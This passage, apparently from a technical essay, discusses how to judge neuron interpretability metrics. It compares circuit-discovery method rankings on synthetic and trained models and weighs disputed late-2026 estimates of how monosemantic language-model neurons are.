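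| EAP, optimal-ablation baseline | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, baseline from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching on whole components, with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
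| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP with IG-activations ranks first on the known circuit and also does very well on both trained models. The rankings below first place differ a lot. Excluding the random scores, the known-circuit ranking has a rank correlation of −0.03 with the GPT-2 ranking and 0.65 with the Qwen ranking.

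Exact patching distorts these figures because it ranks last on the synthetic model's known circuit, first on GPT-2 and ninth of ten on Qwen. Without it, the synthetic model's rankings correlate with those of the two trained models at 0.34 and 0.58, while the trained models' rankings correlate with each other at 0.89. On this evidence, rankings from another trained model are a better guide to how the metrics will rank on a trained model than rankings from the synthetic one.

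Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring, though. The distance for trained models is computed by replacing activations with those from altered inputs, which *MIB* notes favours methods that use the same baseline. EAP with a mean or optimal-ablation baseline ranks second and third on the known circuit but does poorly on GPT-2. If we leave out these two methods as well, the known-circuit ranking has a correlation of about 0.7 with each trained model's. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only seven methods and one synthetic network, and choosing which methods to leave out after seeing the results favours the synthetic model.

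The poor result for exact patching is puzzling, because this method measures each connection's effect directly instead of estimating it. *MIB* suggests two possible reasons: exact patching is slow, so it ran on fewer examples, and the effects of changing connections separately may not predict the effect of changing them together. The shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain the 0.28, since noise should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. Whatever the cause, the result counts against using effects measured one connection at a time to find this circuit, but it does not show that those effects were measured wrongly.

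A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret in a trained model. *MIB* looked for a variable that stores whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. The best match agreed with the intended program in 65% of interventions in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2, and the paper treats Gemma's results as chance. The models may lack such a variable, or they may store it in a form that the methods cannot find. The designer of a hand-built adding network would know whether it contained the variable.

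### Why the mix of real roles matters

The designer of a realistic test has to decide how many neurons of each kind to plant. This mix affects a label's precision, and therefore how far users can trust it. For the procedure in the earlier three-by-three table, the label "polysemantic" would be right 32% of the time in a network with 90% monosemantic, 7% polysemantic and 3% diffuse neurons, and 69% of the time if those shares were 20%, 50% and 30% respectively.

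In late 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about which kind of mix is closer to the truth. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

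A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent language models have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the input:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

The gate g controls whether the neuron is active, and u can be positive or negative. If g is 2, SiLU(g) is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 when u is 1 and −1.76 when u is −1. If g is −5, the activation is close to zero for both values of u.

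Counting poles makes a network look cleaner than counting neurons does. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for French text, −1 for legal text and 0 for text that is both or neither. Each pole responds to one kind of text, so both count as clean. But the neuron's influence profile has two entries of equal size, so its effective number of features is 2. If the designer's key treats such neurons as polysemantic, a network could have 90% clean poles but a much lower share of monosemantic neurons.

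The estimate also depends on how weak activations are treated, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron in the audits activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Suppose a neuron has an influence of 1 from its main feature and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 from three related ones. Its effective number of features is 1.43, so a rule with a limit of 1.5 would call it monosemantic. Its ratio r, from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, is 1/1.7 = 0.59, far below the 0.999 threshold. The two rules would therefore rate a network made entirely of such neurons as 100% and 0% monosemantic, respectively.

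It can also be unclear what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this spread to related features recursive generalisation, and argues that it explains most of what looks like polysemanticity. A designer who listed the three strings as separate features would record the neuron as polysemantic.

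An observer may also lack the concept that unites a neuron's triggers. A comment under the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who didn't know the concept could decide that the quantity must be polysemantic.

Earlier studies had reached very different figures. Cammarata cites a 2023 study of a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

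If this is right, designers should not take their mix of roles from older networks. It would also limit the relevance of *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), which studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The paper found that neurons explained AlexNet less completely and less clearly than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons.

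### Which activations matter

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that published a more technical companion study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is evidence that weak activations contribute little on average, which would be surprising if diffuse neurons were important to the model's performance. But it does not show that the strong activations are monosemantic, because a neuron that is strongly active for both cats and cars, and silent otherwise, would also pass this test.

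Tigges and colleagues counted each neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it, then grouping activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. The procedure covers both what drives a neuron and what the neuron does, but it relies on attribution methods whose results can't be checked against known answers here.

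AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and one passage in 100 activated the neuron, only 16% of the passages it picked out would actually activate it.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing the ablated neuron's activations with the simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

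In a reply later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned whether the sparsity result holds at other scales. For each of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
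| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept, partly because the two studies counted neurons differently. Goodfire's figure excludes one expert, which is active on every token and which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

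The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody had yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

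These results do not contradict the 90% figure, because they measure how many neurons are needed at once, not how many jobs each neuron has. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each had only one job. The results matter more for the size of synthetic tests, because a metric that can rank 100 neurons may do much worse when hundreds of thousands contribute to each prediction.

The choice of texts could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should predict behaviour in new situations, and suggests testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post identifies a gap in the evidence, but it reports no experiments and so doesn't show that the descriptions fail. The designer of a synthetic model can test this more cleanly by holding back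 some combinations of features until the metric has assigned roles to the neurons.

### What fires a neuron and what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at neurons' outputs. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what these vectors contribute and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

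One of their examples shows why this can be true even if neurons respond to a mixture of inputs. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by these unrelated triggers, but it has a single function judging by its output. An automated description of when it activates did not mention "John".

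The 1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in the sense used for influence profiles. Any number of features can drive a neuron, but the neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, in the direction of w or −w. A vector can still mix concepts, so the finding is informative. Three invented neurons show how the counts can differ:

| Neuron | Features that drive it | Largest number of jobs for one sign, judged by triggers | Unrelated concepts added at once |
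|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for passwords and Gospels, adds "John" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Positive for French, negative for legal text, adds one concept for each sign | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive for cats only, adds both "cat" and "car" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A feature-influence metric should classify the first two neurons as polysemantic and the third as monosemantic. The study's measure of outputs would single out only the third. A disagreement between the metric and the measure would not mean that either had failed.

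*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats neurons as polysemantic because each activation contributes to several features of a computation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 1% finding, because those features can be related, and Shone and Dunlap counted only unrelated concepts.

Their results on facts are less favourable to single-neuron metrics. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over neurons that are individually easy to interpret, and ablating neurons one at a time could miss all of them.

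In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both their triggers and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons can evidently be useful without having perfectly clean roles.

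### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression in both places would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. These arguments are theoretical and concern well-trained models at or near full capacity.

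Linsefors also points to empirical results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into simpler subcomponents. VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in MLPs than there are neurons, so the subcomponents would not need to share neurons. But VPD is itself an interpretability method, and nobody can check that it found the right number in a trained model. Even a correct count would not show what single neurons do, because features in directions rotated away from the neurons can make them polysemantic without superposition.

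While this dispute remains open, a designer can run the same test on several mixes of roles, such as the two in the calculation above, and include the kinds of neuron raised in the dispute: gated neurons with a different job for each sign, neurons with a main feature and weaker related ones, and neurons with several triggers but a single output. Using several mixes would also show whether a metric's error rates stay the same when the mix changes, as that calculation assumed.
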